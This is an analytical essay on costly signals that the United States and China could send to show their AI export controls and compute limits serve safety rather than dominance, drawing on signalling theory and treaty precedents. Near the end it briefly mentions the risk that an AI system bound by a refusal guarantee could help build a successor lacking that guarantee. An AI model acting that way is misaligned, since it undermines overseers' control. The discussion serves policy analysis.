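# Costly signals that leading AI states could send to show sincere safety motives

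## The charge that AI safety is a cover for dominance

Governments whose companies build the most powerful AI have begun to restrict who else may buy the chips it runs on, and sometimes who may use the finished systems. They say these limits protect against a dangerous technology, and researchers and company heads defend wider limits for the same reason. Other governments often suspect that the real purpose is to stay ahead. Scholars of international relations know this problem from arms control and from crises, where a government can claim good intentions whether or not it has them. Their usual remedy is the costly signal, an act that a government would be unwilling to take if it lacked the motive it professes. Applying this to AI means identifying limits that a state seeking dominance would refuse to accept on itself.

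### Frontier AI and the states that lead

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use (cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (including the loss of human control over a system) and wider disruption, for example of labour markets. It also describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their dangers emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in the wrong rules, and one that waits may leave its people unprotected.

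If everyone could see the danger of AI, few would question a government's motives for wanting limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that nuclear engineers work with accepted risk thresholds that go back to the Cold War, but governments have yet to agree on any for AI. A sceptical government therefore has no agreed standard for checking the claim that a system is too dangerous to spread. The nearest thing to a shared assessment is the report by Bengio and colleagues, for which more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated advisers. The report's list of those countries and bodies includes China but not the United States.

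The United States leads in AI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the House of Representatives in April that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by several months or more. The gap in money and computing power is wider. Four American companies together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. China is well ahead of nearly every other country. American and Chinese companies own most of the world's large AI infrastructure, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), and ORF (2026), an Indian think tank, finds that frontier research, computing power and investment are increasingly concentrated in a few jurisdictions. "Leading state" here means chiefly the United States and, in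 relation to most other countries, China.

### The limits in force and the limits proposed

Export controls on chips are the main limit so far. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised processors, American firms design most of the best ones, and governments can block shipments of hardware more easily than the spread of ideas. The United States began restricting sales to China in October 2022. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier models, both military and civilian.

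The policy has been inconsistent. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it and then loosened some controls. It let Nvidia sell China its H200 processor, a powerful chip though not the newest, with a 25 per cent tariff. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

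The administration tightened export controls again in November 2026. Under a rule in force since 19 November, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Chinese firms had been renting access abroad to chips they could not import, and the rule is meant to stop this. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the department fears that buyers there will pass them on. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

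More US chip restrictions may follow within weeks. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200 (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Beijing had already denounced the plan in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

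Washington has also restricted finished models once. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic switched the models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). By the end of the month, the department had authorised their release to certain trusted partners (Mayer Brown, 2026, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*). The controls were temporary, but Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, recalls that they shocked Europe.

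Licences for large training runs and caps on computing power would go further than any of these measures. A licence would require a developer to ask permission before training a model above a compute threshold, which is a set amount of computation counted in operations (FLOP). A cap would limit the computing power that a country or company may hold or use. Chatham House suggests that the United States and its partners consider compute thresholds that would affect who can train powerful AI. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) listed country-by-country caps among the ideas still pending in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Unlike export controls, which determine who gets chips, training licences and caps would determine what people may do with them, and could in principle bind American laboratories as tightly as foreign ones.

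### One policy, two possible motives

Chinese officials have put the charge most bluntly. After the November rule, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United States had repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security and was unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, as 蔺 (2026) reported in *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*. In July, the commerce ministry had called American threats to sanction Chinese AI companies a form of "AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

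The logic of the charge does not depend on who makes it. Suppose one government fears an AI catastrophe and another wants only to keep its lead. The first would want fewer developers because that means fewer chances of an accident and less pressure to skip tests, and the second because it means fewer rivals. Both would sign the same export order and explain it in the same words, so an outsider could not tell from the order and the explanation which government had issued it.

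In the American debate over AI exports, safety and dominance motives are closely linked. Winter-Levy interviewed officials, companies and analysts and found a camp that favoured what he called a strategy of control. Its members wanted to keep strategic assets on American or closely allied soil, prevent a race among many AI powers in which everyone cuts corners, and preserve a lead. Only the argument about racing concerns AI safety in the usual sense, but all three lead to the same licence requirement.

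Advocates are also open about wanting to lead. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Chan told Congress that the United States must keep its edge and should also consider common safety protocols with China. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in one essay for both a global slowdown and continued chip restrictions on China, which annoyed Beijing (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

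The official reasons for the November rule give a sceptic little basis for judging the motive behind it. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, cited both America's position as global leader and the need to keep sensitive technology from threatening national security. It did not mention accidents or loss of control. "National security" is broad enough to cover both a fear of AI-designed weapons and a fear of losing America's lead.

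Some details of the rules do support the suspicion. The same chip, shipped to the same city in Malaysia, needs a licence if the buyer is Malaysian but may not need one if the buyer's parent company is American. The June order also treated people differently by nationality. Both distinctions could have innocent explanations, since American companies are easier for American officials to supervise and export law is designed to deal with foreigners. The H200 sales suggest a third motive, commerce, because a government mainly afraid of Chinese AI, or mainly determined to stay ahead of it, would be unlikely to license chips by the hundred thousand.

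The charge also proves less than its proponents sometimes suppose, because a limit that helps the state proposing it may still be a sensible precaution. Chan told Congress that American evaluators had found Chinese models weaker in basic safety features, including resistance to "jailbreaking", the use of tricks to make a model ignore its safeguards. A government concerned only with preventing catastrophe could reasonably want to keep chips from developers with weaker safeguards. Self-interest stops the safety argument from serving as evidence of motive, but does not refute it.

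Poorer states object partly to their dependence on leading AI states. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) objects that many countries must govern technologies they did not shape, on timelines they do not control. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* treats a dominant power's unilateral limits on AI infrastructure as a problem of global justice. Such countries would still depend on a leading state even if it were perfectly sincere, so a signal of motive can answer only part of their objection.

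China both makes this charge and is open to it. Its commerce ministry complained of hegemony in the same statement that said some Chinese models had reached leading levels of capability. For countries such as Kenya and Indonesia, Beijing is one of the two capitals whose decisions matter. Chatham House warns that controls over AI infrastructure work only as long as Washington or Beijing remains willing to maintain them. Chinese talk of safety therefore invites the same doubts as American talk. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security listed six principal risks of AI in a September essay, including the threat to the country's political regime. A smaller state may reasonably wonder whose security a Chinese proposal for limits would serve.

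### Cheap talk and costly signals

A used-car seller tells every buyer that the engine is sound. Economists call this cheap talk because it costs the same to say whether or not it is true. It proves little, so a sensible buyer ignores it. Now suppose the seller offers to pay for all engine repairs for two years. This offer is a costly signal. It costs almost nothing if the engine is sound, but could cost as much as the car sold for if the engine is failing. Sellers of bad cars will mostly not make it, so the buyer can learn something from it.

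A costly signal can show sincerity only if it would burden an insincere state more than a sincere one. A ban on chip exports costs American companies a great deal in lost sales, but a government seeking dominance might gladly accept that loss because the ban serves its aim.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals somewhat differently, as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down. It distinguishes four mechanisms:

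- Tying hands means making a public commitment that it would hurt to break, such as a pledge to test AI models.
- Sunk costs fall at the start, as when a government builds expensive testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall later and keep falling, as with continuing checks on how data centres use their chips.
- Reducible costs also come up front, but the sender can earn them back over time, for example by investing in AI models whose workings people can understand.

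A signal can show how much a state will give up for a safety measure, but not that safety is its only motive. Governments hardly ever have a single motive. A cabinet may contain one minister who fears runaway AI, another who wants to beat China and a third who worries about chip sales, and all three may vote for the same measure. If a leading state accepts a limit that it expects to shorten its lead by six months, and keeps to it, observers can infer that it values the limit's benefits, including safety, at least as much as those six months. They cannot infer from this that the state no longer cares about its lead.

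### Four measures and two precedents

Four self-binding measures, rules that limit the state proposing them as well as others, are the main candidates for such a signal:

- The leading state could place its own laboratories under the limits and inspections that it asks of foreign ones.
- It could let an independent body decide where the thresholds lie, and so give up the power to draw them just above its own systems and just below a rival's.
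- It could attach a sunset clause, which ends a limit on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, so that a temporary precaution cannot quietly become a permanent ranking.
- It could share benefits, giving other states access to AI systems, computing power, know-how or income in return for their restraint.

Earlier treaties combined restraint and reward in similar ways, and writers on AI often turn to the nuclear ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field.

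Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons, while the other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted international inspections. In return, the five promised to help with peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut back the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the richer countries, which used most of them, had to go first. Developing countries had ten more years to comply and, after a 1990 amendment, received money from a common fund for switching to substitutes.

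## The case that self-binding can reveal a sincere motive

Supporters of costly signals argue that a sceptical state can judge a leading state's motives without relying on trust, by working out which acts would not be worthwhile for a government that only wants to keep its lead and then watching whether the leading state performs one of them. This reasoning began in the economics of hiring. Political scientists applied it to military crises and then to relations between rivals, and in 2023 the CSET report *Decoding Intentions* applied it to AI.

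### Why the cost has to differ

An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed how the employer could learn this from a degree, even if students learned nothing useful while earning it. In the paper's example, workers in one group are each worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are each worth 2. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1, counting effort as well as fees, and a more productive worker half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a set level and 1 to everyone else.

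Suppose the bar is 1.5 units. A less productive worker who studied would earn 2 but spend 1.5, so they do better to skip school and take the lower wage. A more productive worker would earn 2 and spend only 0.75, so they do better to study. The employer finds that everyone with the education is worth 2 and has no reason to change the pay scale. Economists say such a signal separates the two groups. Any bar between 1 and 2 would do the same. If the bar were below 1, both groups would study, and if it were above 2, neither would. In either case the groups would pool, and the employer would learn nothing from their choices.

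The result depends on education costing the more productive workers less, which Spence calls a critical assumption. If it cost everyone the same, everyone facing the same pay scale would make the same choice. The absolute cost matters much less. Raising the education level required for higher pay from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no new information and leaves the more productive workers worse off.

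Spence also notes that a signal can be informative for one kind of job and useless for another. Similarly, a government's spending on AI test laboratories could show that it takes testing seriously without showing whether it would ever let a rival catch up. Spence reserves the word "signal" for things that applicants can change, which excludes traits such as age. Sceptics may hold a leading state's form of government or past conduct against it, and it cannot quickly change either, but it can change the rules for its own laboratories.

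### From job markets to rival states

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying one's own hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to study how a state could make its commitments believable. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands from sinking costs at the outset. In his account, a leader who breaks a public promise suffers mainly from the anger of audiences at home, whereas a leader who mobilises troops sinks costs.

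Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between commitment and signalling. The difference matters for AI because tying its hands can make even a state with bad motives keep its word, if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. A sunk cost doesn't constrain what the state does next, so observers can use it only as evidence of the state's motives.

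Fearon's leaders want to prove that they will fight, whereas a leading AI state wants others to believe that it will not take advantage of them. Scholars call this reassurance and study it mainly as an answer to the security dilemma, in which two states that want only safety arm against each other because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Several scholars see a way out in military restraint, including Glaser, whose *Realists as Optimists* (1994) is a leading statement of the hopeful view. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) summarises the argument that a state that cuts its arms, or passes up an easy chance to expand, gives up something that an aggressor values and a peaceful state has little use for.

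Andrew Kydd turned this into a formal model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states would. In the version that Yoder and Haynes set out, two states choose whether to cooperate in each of two rounds. A benign state gets 2 when both cooperate and 1 from exploiting the other's cooperation. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either kind loses 1 if it cooperates and the other does not, and gets 0 if neither cooperates.

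A state's behaviour in the first meeting serves as the signal. If little is at stake, a hostile state may behave well so that it can cheat later for a bigger prize, so its good behaviour proves nothing. If too much is at stake, even a benign state will not dare to cooperate. Critics of reassurance call this the Goldilocks problem and doubt that states can find stakes of the right size. Kydd showed that, in theory, such stakes always exist, however little two benign states trust each other.

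States that deeply distrust each other have to start with small stakes, and they have little room to get the size wrong. With the payoffs above, if each state sees a one-in-five chance that the other is benign, the first meeting separates benign states from hostile ones when its stakes are between 40 and 67 per cent of the second's. If each sees only a one-in-twenty chance, the range shrinks to between 10 and 11 per cent.

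The range never shrinks to nothing, because both kinds of state lose equally when the other side cheats, but only the hostile kind gains by cheating. The hostile state therefore always gives up more by cooperating. This is Spence's assumption again, with the forgone gain from cheating in place of the extra burden of study.

Governments may be able to avoid some of the risk by signaling through domestic policy. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, Roseanne McManus and her co-authors argue that domestic policies are often better than arms cuts at building trust between rivals. Such policies give evidence of a state's intentions without leaving it open to exploitation. Limits on domestic AI laboratories partly fit this description. A government that fears accidents benefits from safer laboratories at home whatever other governments do. It still runs some risk, because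 a rival that did not adopt similar limits could use the time to catch up.

### When a leading state would send the signal

The same logic yields a test for any self-binding measure. Let V be the value to the leading state of the cooperation that it hopes to win from others. Let S be the value that it puts on the safety gained, and C the advantage that it loses. The state will accept the measure if

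V + S > C

An invented example shows how self-binding can distinguish a sincere motive from a protectionist one. Suppose other states' cooperation is worth 30 to the leading state, and capping its own laboratories would lose it an advantage worth 40. A sincere state values the added safety at 25, so it gains 15 overall if the cap secures cooperation. A protectionist state, which wants limits only to protect its lead, values the added safety at 0, so it loses 10. Either state could offer other countries cash instead, but cash would make no laboratory safer, so the offer would not reveal which motive the state has.

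| Offer | Sincere state (S = 25) | Protectionist state (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on its own laboratories (C = 40) | 30 + 25 − 40 = 15, accepts | 30 − 40 = −10, refuses |
| Cash payment of 20 | 30 − 20 = 10, pays | 30 − 20 = 10, pays |
| Cash payment of 35 | 30 − 35 = −5, refuses | 30 − 35 = −5, refuses |

The payment of 20 does not reveal a state's motive because both states make it. No other amount would separate them either, because both would pay anything below 30 and neither would pay more. The cap works because it trades advantage for safety, and only a state that cares about safety finds that trade worthwhile. The signal must therefore require a state to give up some dominance, and a large expense of another kind is not a substitute.

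In this example, a measure separates the two states if it requires a sacrifice of between 30 and 55. Both states would gain from adopting a measure that requires less. Above 55, even the sincere state would lose by adopting it, so a sceptic who demands a sacrifice of 60 will see every government refuse and learn nothing from the refusals.

Larger rewards make the signal easier to fake. If other states doubled the value of their cooperation to 60, the protectionist would accept the cap too, and only a measure costing more than 60 would expose it. Sceptical states should therefore promise only a small reward for a modest measure if they want to learn from it.

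The example also assumes that both states value their lead and other states' cooperation equally, which is unlikely. A protectionist probably values its lead more, which makes the two easier to tell apart. But it may also value foreign restraint more, because restraint keeps rivals behind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It points out that an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from calming its adversaries, since it can exploit them later. If foreign cooperation were worth 45 to the protectionist, it would accept the cap at a cost of 40. Only a measure costing between 45 and 55 would then separate it from the sincere state.

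### What a listener should conclude

Some protectionist governments will send the signal anyway. They may misjudge what they will lose, plan to cheat, or give way to a minister who really worries about safety. Some sincere governments will fail to send it because their own industry blocks the law. A sceptical state therefore has to estimate how much more often sincere governments send the signal than protectionist ones do. It can then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to update its belief that a government is sincere.

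Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sincere states send the signal 90 per cent of the time and protectionist states 30 per cent. A sceptical government initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the leading state is sincere. Out of 100 such states, 30 would be sincere, and 27 of those would send the signal. The other 70 would be protectionist, and 21 of those would send it too. Of the 48 senders, 27 would be sincere, so a government that sees the signal should raise its estimate from 30 per cent to 56 per cent.

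A government that starts with a 5 per cent belief that the sending state is sincere should rise only to 14 per cent. The signal triples the odds because sincere states send it three times as often as insincere ones, but tripling odds of 1 to 19 gives only 3 to 19. A government must start at 25 per cent or higher for the signal to bring it to at least even odds. Two reasonable governments can therefore see the same act and still disagree about whether the state is probably sincere.

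A refusal is also evidence about motive. Of the same 100 states, 52 would not send the signal, and only 3 of those would be sincere. A government that initially saw a 30 per cent chance that the leading state was sincere should lower that to about 6 per cent if the state refuses the measure. With these numbers, a leading state that calls for limits and then refuses to accept them itself loses almost as much trust as it could have gained by accepting.

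The most effective way to move a firm doubter is to choose a measure that protectionists hardly ever accept. If only 5 per cent of them sent the signal, the government that started out 5 per cent confident in the sender's sincerity would become 49 per cent confident. Persuading the last few sincere states to send it would add very little by comparison. If every sincere state sent it and 30 per cent of protectionists still did too, that government's confidence would reach only 15 per cent.

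A second signal as strong as the first would raise the probability that the same government is sincere from 14 per cent to 32, and a third would raise it to 59. These figures hold only if each signal is independent evidence. A protectionist that had planned a long deception would send all three, so a listener who suspected such a plan should give the later ones less weight.

Sceptical states may not need to be sure that a leading state's motive is sincere. Patell and Guest observe that adversaries who are uncertain about American intentions may need only enough reassurance to keep them from extreme steps such as preventive war. A smaller country deciding whether to accept a compute threshold also weighs what it would gain, so it might reasonably sign even if it puts the chance of sincerity well below 50%.

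### Four kinds of cost

The calculations so far treat the cost C as a single number, but in practice it also matters when the state incurs the cost and whether it can avoid it. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) points out that Fearon's two mechanisms cover only two of the four combinations of timing and avoidability.

| | The state pays whatever it does later | What the state pays depends on what it does later |
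|---|---|---|
| It pays at the outset | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| It pays later | Instalment cost | Tying hands |

An American nuclear base in an allied country illustrates the left-hand column. Building it is a sunk cost, and running it is an instalment cost, which Quek puts at roughly $260 million a year for one NATO base. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost. A government pays for them now and recovers part of the money through lower losses if it goes to war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Most real signals combine several kinds of cost.

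A state may stop its instalments, which it cannot do with sunk costs. Quek argues that where this is likely, instalments may need the support of tied hands. Inspections of AI laboratories are an example, because a government that admits inspectors this year can expel them next year. Sceptics would therefore want a treaty or a penalty that deters expulsion.

Quek wrote mainly about threats, and Patell and Guest adapt his scheme to promises of restraint. In their version, a reducible cost is a deposit of assets that the leading state places in escrow. The state recovers the assets if it keeps its promise and forfeits them if it does not. Patell and Guest think sunk and instalment costs are poorly suited to such promises, because an aggressive state on its way to overwhelming power will bear those costs and wait. They are more hopeful about reducible costs, but warn that the gains from AI could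 come to exceed any deposit.

CSET applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI in case studies of military systems, American support for "democratic AI" and companies' decisions about releasing language models. It mainly wanted to help governments avoid misreading one another and escalating by accident, so its examples need a further check before they can count as evidence of a safety motive. Testing facilities and more interpretable models cost money, but a protectionist would gladly pay for both because they also help its companies build better products. CSET counts licensing rules for algorithms among the sunk costs, but established companies may welcome such rules if they burden newcomers more. Accounting for the use of chips in data centres is a more promising example, provided that foreigners can see the accounts.

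Some costly signals also give a sceptic little evidence that a state would give up any of its lead. CSET warns that by promoting democratic AI, the United States risks a breach with partners who do not share its principles and exposes itself to charges of hypocrisy. Both would lose the United States goodwill without reducing its lead.

Companies do much of the innovating, and CSET notes that their interests may differ from those of their home governments. A promise from Washington to hold back would mean little if American laboratories could ignore it. But CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes matching words and actions from governments and companies as a powerful source of costly signals. A company that lobbied for a cap on its own training runs would make its government's support for the cap easier to believe.

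### What a protectionist would lose

When a leading state places its own laboratories under the limits and inspections that foreign ones face, it incurs mostly an instalment cost, which continues over time through slower training and outside inspections of its data centres. A protectionist state would lose the lead over other countries' systems that it wanted limits to protect. It would also lose secrecy, and with it the option of quietly breaking the rules. Inspections also tie the state's hands, because they expose it to a penalty if it later breaks the rules. A protectionist state would lose much less under a limit far above anything its laboratories planned to build, or one that exempted military projects.

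Letting an independent body set the thresholds mainly ties the state's hands, because the state can take the power back only by openly overruling the experts. Yoder and Haynes include joining institutions that constrain a state among the known ways to signal benign intentions. A protectionist state would lose the ability to set thresholds that suit its own companies. A sincere state gives up the same power but minds less, because it wants the thresholds set where the danger begins, and a competent body would try to set them there. If the leading state appoints the experts or keeps a veto, it has given up very little.

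Sunset clauses are harder to place in Quek's grid. The leading state gives up nothing until the limit is about to expire, when it has to persuade other countries to renew the limit if it wants to keep it. This is closest to tying hands, and a protectionist state would lose the permanence it wanted.

But expiry can hurt a sincere state too. If one unfriendly government can block renewal while the danger remains, a state that fears catastrophe could lose protection that it values. S in the condition could then be negative, and the sincere state might be the one that refuses the clause. A sunset clause better separates sincere states from insincere ones if renewal depends on evidence of danger, which a sincere state would expect to find. The leading state gives up nothing by accepting a clause that it can renew alone.

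Benefit-sharing can impose almost any of Quek's costs. A single payment is a sunk cost, like the cash in the invented example. A yearly share of AI income is an instalment cost, which a protectionist might pay so that other states don't challenge its lead. If the leading state deposits assets that it would forfeit for breaking its own limits, that is a reducible cost, and a state that planned to break those limits would expect to lose the deposit.

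What the state shares matters even more. A protectionist state may be happy to share access to finished AI systems, because users come to depend on the supplier. Sharing computing power and know-how that help others build competing systems would directly reduce its lead. But a sincere state also has reason to withhold these, since spreading the ability to build powerful AI can spread the danger. Refusing to share them is therefore weaker evidence of a protectionist motive than refusing to admit inspectors.

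A protectionist offered a choice of measures would pick the one that sacrificed the least advantage and ask for full credit. Sceptical states can prevent this by rewarding only a package. Suppose that inspections and an independent threshold would each reduce a state's advantage by 20, that a sincere state values the safety from each at 12.5, and that cooperation is worth 30. A protectionist would accept either measure alone in return for cooperation. If other states required both, it would refuse, because it would lose 40 to gain 30. The sincere state would also gain 25 in safety, so it would accept both and come out 15 ahead.

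## The case that signals would be disbelieved or would cost the lead

A leading state could accept inspections and an independent threshold, yet persuade nobody and lose its lead. Scholars of international relations have mostly studied why such signals might not persuade, while American officials and AI companies have mostly warned about losing the lead. Both worries are hard to address at once, because a state seeking dominance could also accept a measure that protects its lead.

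### A rival that fears conquest

Patell and Guest analyse a harder problem than the one sceptical states face over AI licensing. They imagine that AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every sphere indefinitely. A rival that saw this coming might start a war rather than risk being "trampled", their word for ceasing to exist as an independent country. American promises of restraint would therefore have to convince the rival before the United States gained that advantage.

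A government deciding whether to accept a compute threshold usually has less at stake than one deciding whether to go to war. If it misjudges the leading state, it may lose income, influence and some independence, but it will survive and can usually withdraw. A signal too weak to prevent a war might therefore still persuade it to sign. But two of the difficulties that Patell and Guest describe arise in both cases.

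A signal sent today must still convince people after AI has made the sender far stronger. The United States now needs allies, trading partners and a good reputation, but with decisive AI it might need none of them. If AI also makes the American economy many times larger, forfeiting a deposit that looks enormous in 2026 may later be a minor expense.

The type shift problem is that the sender's motives can change. Signalling models usually give each state a fixed type, but elections replace leaders, and leaders may grow more ambitious as domination becomes achievable. AI policy can change quickly even without that temptation, as it did with the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule.

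### Why an aggressive state would pay too

In their appendices, Patell and Guest model the problem as a game. State A, the future AI power, is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal that costs it *m*. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack immediately, starting a war that would cost each side *c*. If B does not attack, A gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. Using it is worth V<sub>D</sub> to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one.

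Suppose the signal is a sunk cost, which A pays whatever it does later, and that B will hold back only if it sees the signal. A restrained A pays in order to avoid the war. An aggressive A pays to avoid the war and also to get its chance at domination. So

- a restrained A pays if *m* ≤ *c*
- an aggressive A pays if *m* ≤ *c* + V<sub>D</sub>

Suppose a war would do 10 units of damage to the leading state, and dominating its rival would be worth 50. A restrained state would sacrifice up to 10 to be believed, because that would avert the war. An aggressive state would sacrifice up to 60, because it would avert the war and also get to dominate. The aggressive state will therefore match any sacrifice the restrained state is willing to make, and requiring a larger one drives out the honest sender first. Instalment costs, which are spread over time, fail for the same reason, since the sender owes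 them however it treats its rival. In Spence's job-market model, education can signal ability because better workers find it easier to acquire. Here the signal requires the same sacrifice from both types of state, and the dishonest one gains more from being believed.

Unlike burning money, limits on AI laboratories can make the sender safer. If a limit brought the restrained state safety worth 25, that state would accept losses of up to 35, still far below the aggressive state's 60. The signal could separate the two types only if the restrained state valued the added safety more than the aggressive state valued domination. Few measures will meet that condition when the prize is world domination, but many more could when it is a few more years of selling the best chips and models. A state that limits its own laboratories therefore has a better chance of showing why it wants a licensing scheme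 than of calming a rival that fears conquest.

### Penalties, escrow and foreclosure guarantees

By contrast, a penalty that A incurs only if it attacks B will deter even an aggressive A if the penalty is at least V<sub>D</sub>, here 50. Both types of A then make and keep the promise, so B is safe even though it learns nothing about A's motives. A rule with a large enough penalty can therefore protect states from a leading state whose sincerity they still doubt.

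Patell and Guest find that penalties can also separate the types, but only in an unusual case. The aggressive state must be so afraid of losing its advantage without using it that it would rather fight at once than make the promise and keep it. With the same figures, it would have to count leaving the advantage unused as a loss of 10 or more, and the penalty would have to be at least 60.

Large penalties are hard to create. The usual one is an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers for breaking a public promise. American voters may not punish a president who breaks a promise to an adversary and gains by it. Foreign governments punish through later dealings, which a dominant state might no longer need. The political scientist Brandon Yoder is similarly doubtful in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026), citing experiments in which the public punished broken assurances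 less than broken threats, or not at all.

The United States could make aggression against other countries somewhat harder politically. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress a firmer say over first strikes and covert action, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. They expect no single measure to be enough but think several together might reassure a rival.

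Escrow would put a state's material assets at risk as well as its reputation, since an independent third party would hold the assets. In the model, a deposit, like a penalty, must be worth at least as much as domination to deter an aggressive state. The parties would also have to decide when to return the deposit, since an aggressive state could wait to get it back and then attack.

Patell and Guest respond by proposing that the United States deposit something it can keep using. It could place a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its word. A state with decisive AI might try to take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the country it had promised not to conquer at the same time. The arrangement might suit a licensing scheme better than a promise not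 to conquer. The leading state would forfeit the chips if it exceeded its own training limits, and the gain from cheating would be small enough that losing a feasible deposit would outweigh it.

A foreclosure guarantee would go further and make the feared act impossible. The United States could build AI systems that lacked the most threatening capabilities, such as the ability to design new kinds of weapons, or that refused to use them against other countries even when ordered to. A rival that was certain of the guarantee would not need to judge American motives.

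Rivals are a long way from being certain that a state's AI systems would honor a guarantee to refuse prohibited tasks. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. A rival would have to check the systems it knew about and satisfy itself that no secret ones existed. Ordinary research by a system that complied with the guarantee could still lead to new weapons, and the system might help build a successor without the guarantee.

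An automatic penalty is less ambitious and has a partial precedent in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. If a party reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Patell and Guest imagine a similar trigger that would lock or degrade important American assets, such as military data centres, after a first strike. The same device could in principle enforce a training limit, though a false alarm would be very damaging.

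The type shift problem can undermine penalties and deposits too, because future leaders may want domination badly enough to pay. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive in this way, and V<sub>B</sub> the loss to B if A then uses its advantage. B will hold back only if

*p* ≤ *c* / V<sub>B</sub>

If B would lose 10 from war and 100 from being trampled, it can tolerate at most a 10 per cent chance of a change that leads to its being trampled. A rival watching American elections could easily estimate a higher chance.

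### Whether anyone can know a great power's intentions

Some scholars think the search for a convincing signal is hopeless even when AI is not involved. In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief from International Security, the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers cannot reach confident conclusions about one another's intentions. Only a handful of people know a state's plans for using force, and they can lie. A state's domestic character is a poor guide, since historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony.

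Rosato thinks observers learn little more from behaviour. Great powers rarely restrain themselves in ways that matter, because doing so could leave them vulnerable and make them look weak. They join institutions but can break the rules, and many have. Even a government that somehow discovered a rival's present intentions could not know its future ones. He later called this outlook "intentions pessimism" in his book *Intentions in Great Power Politics*.

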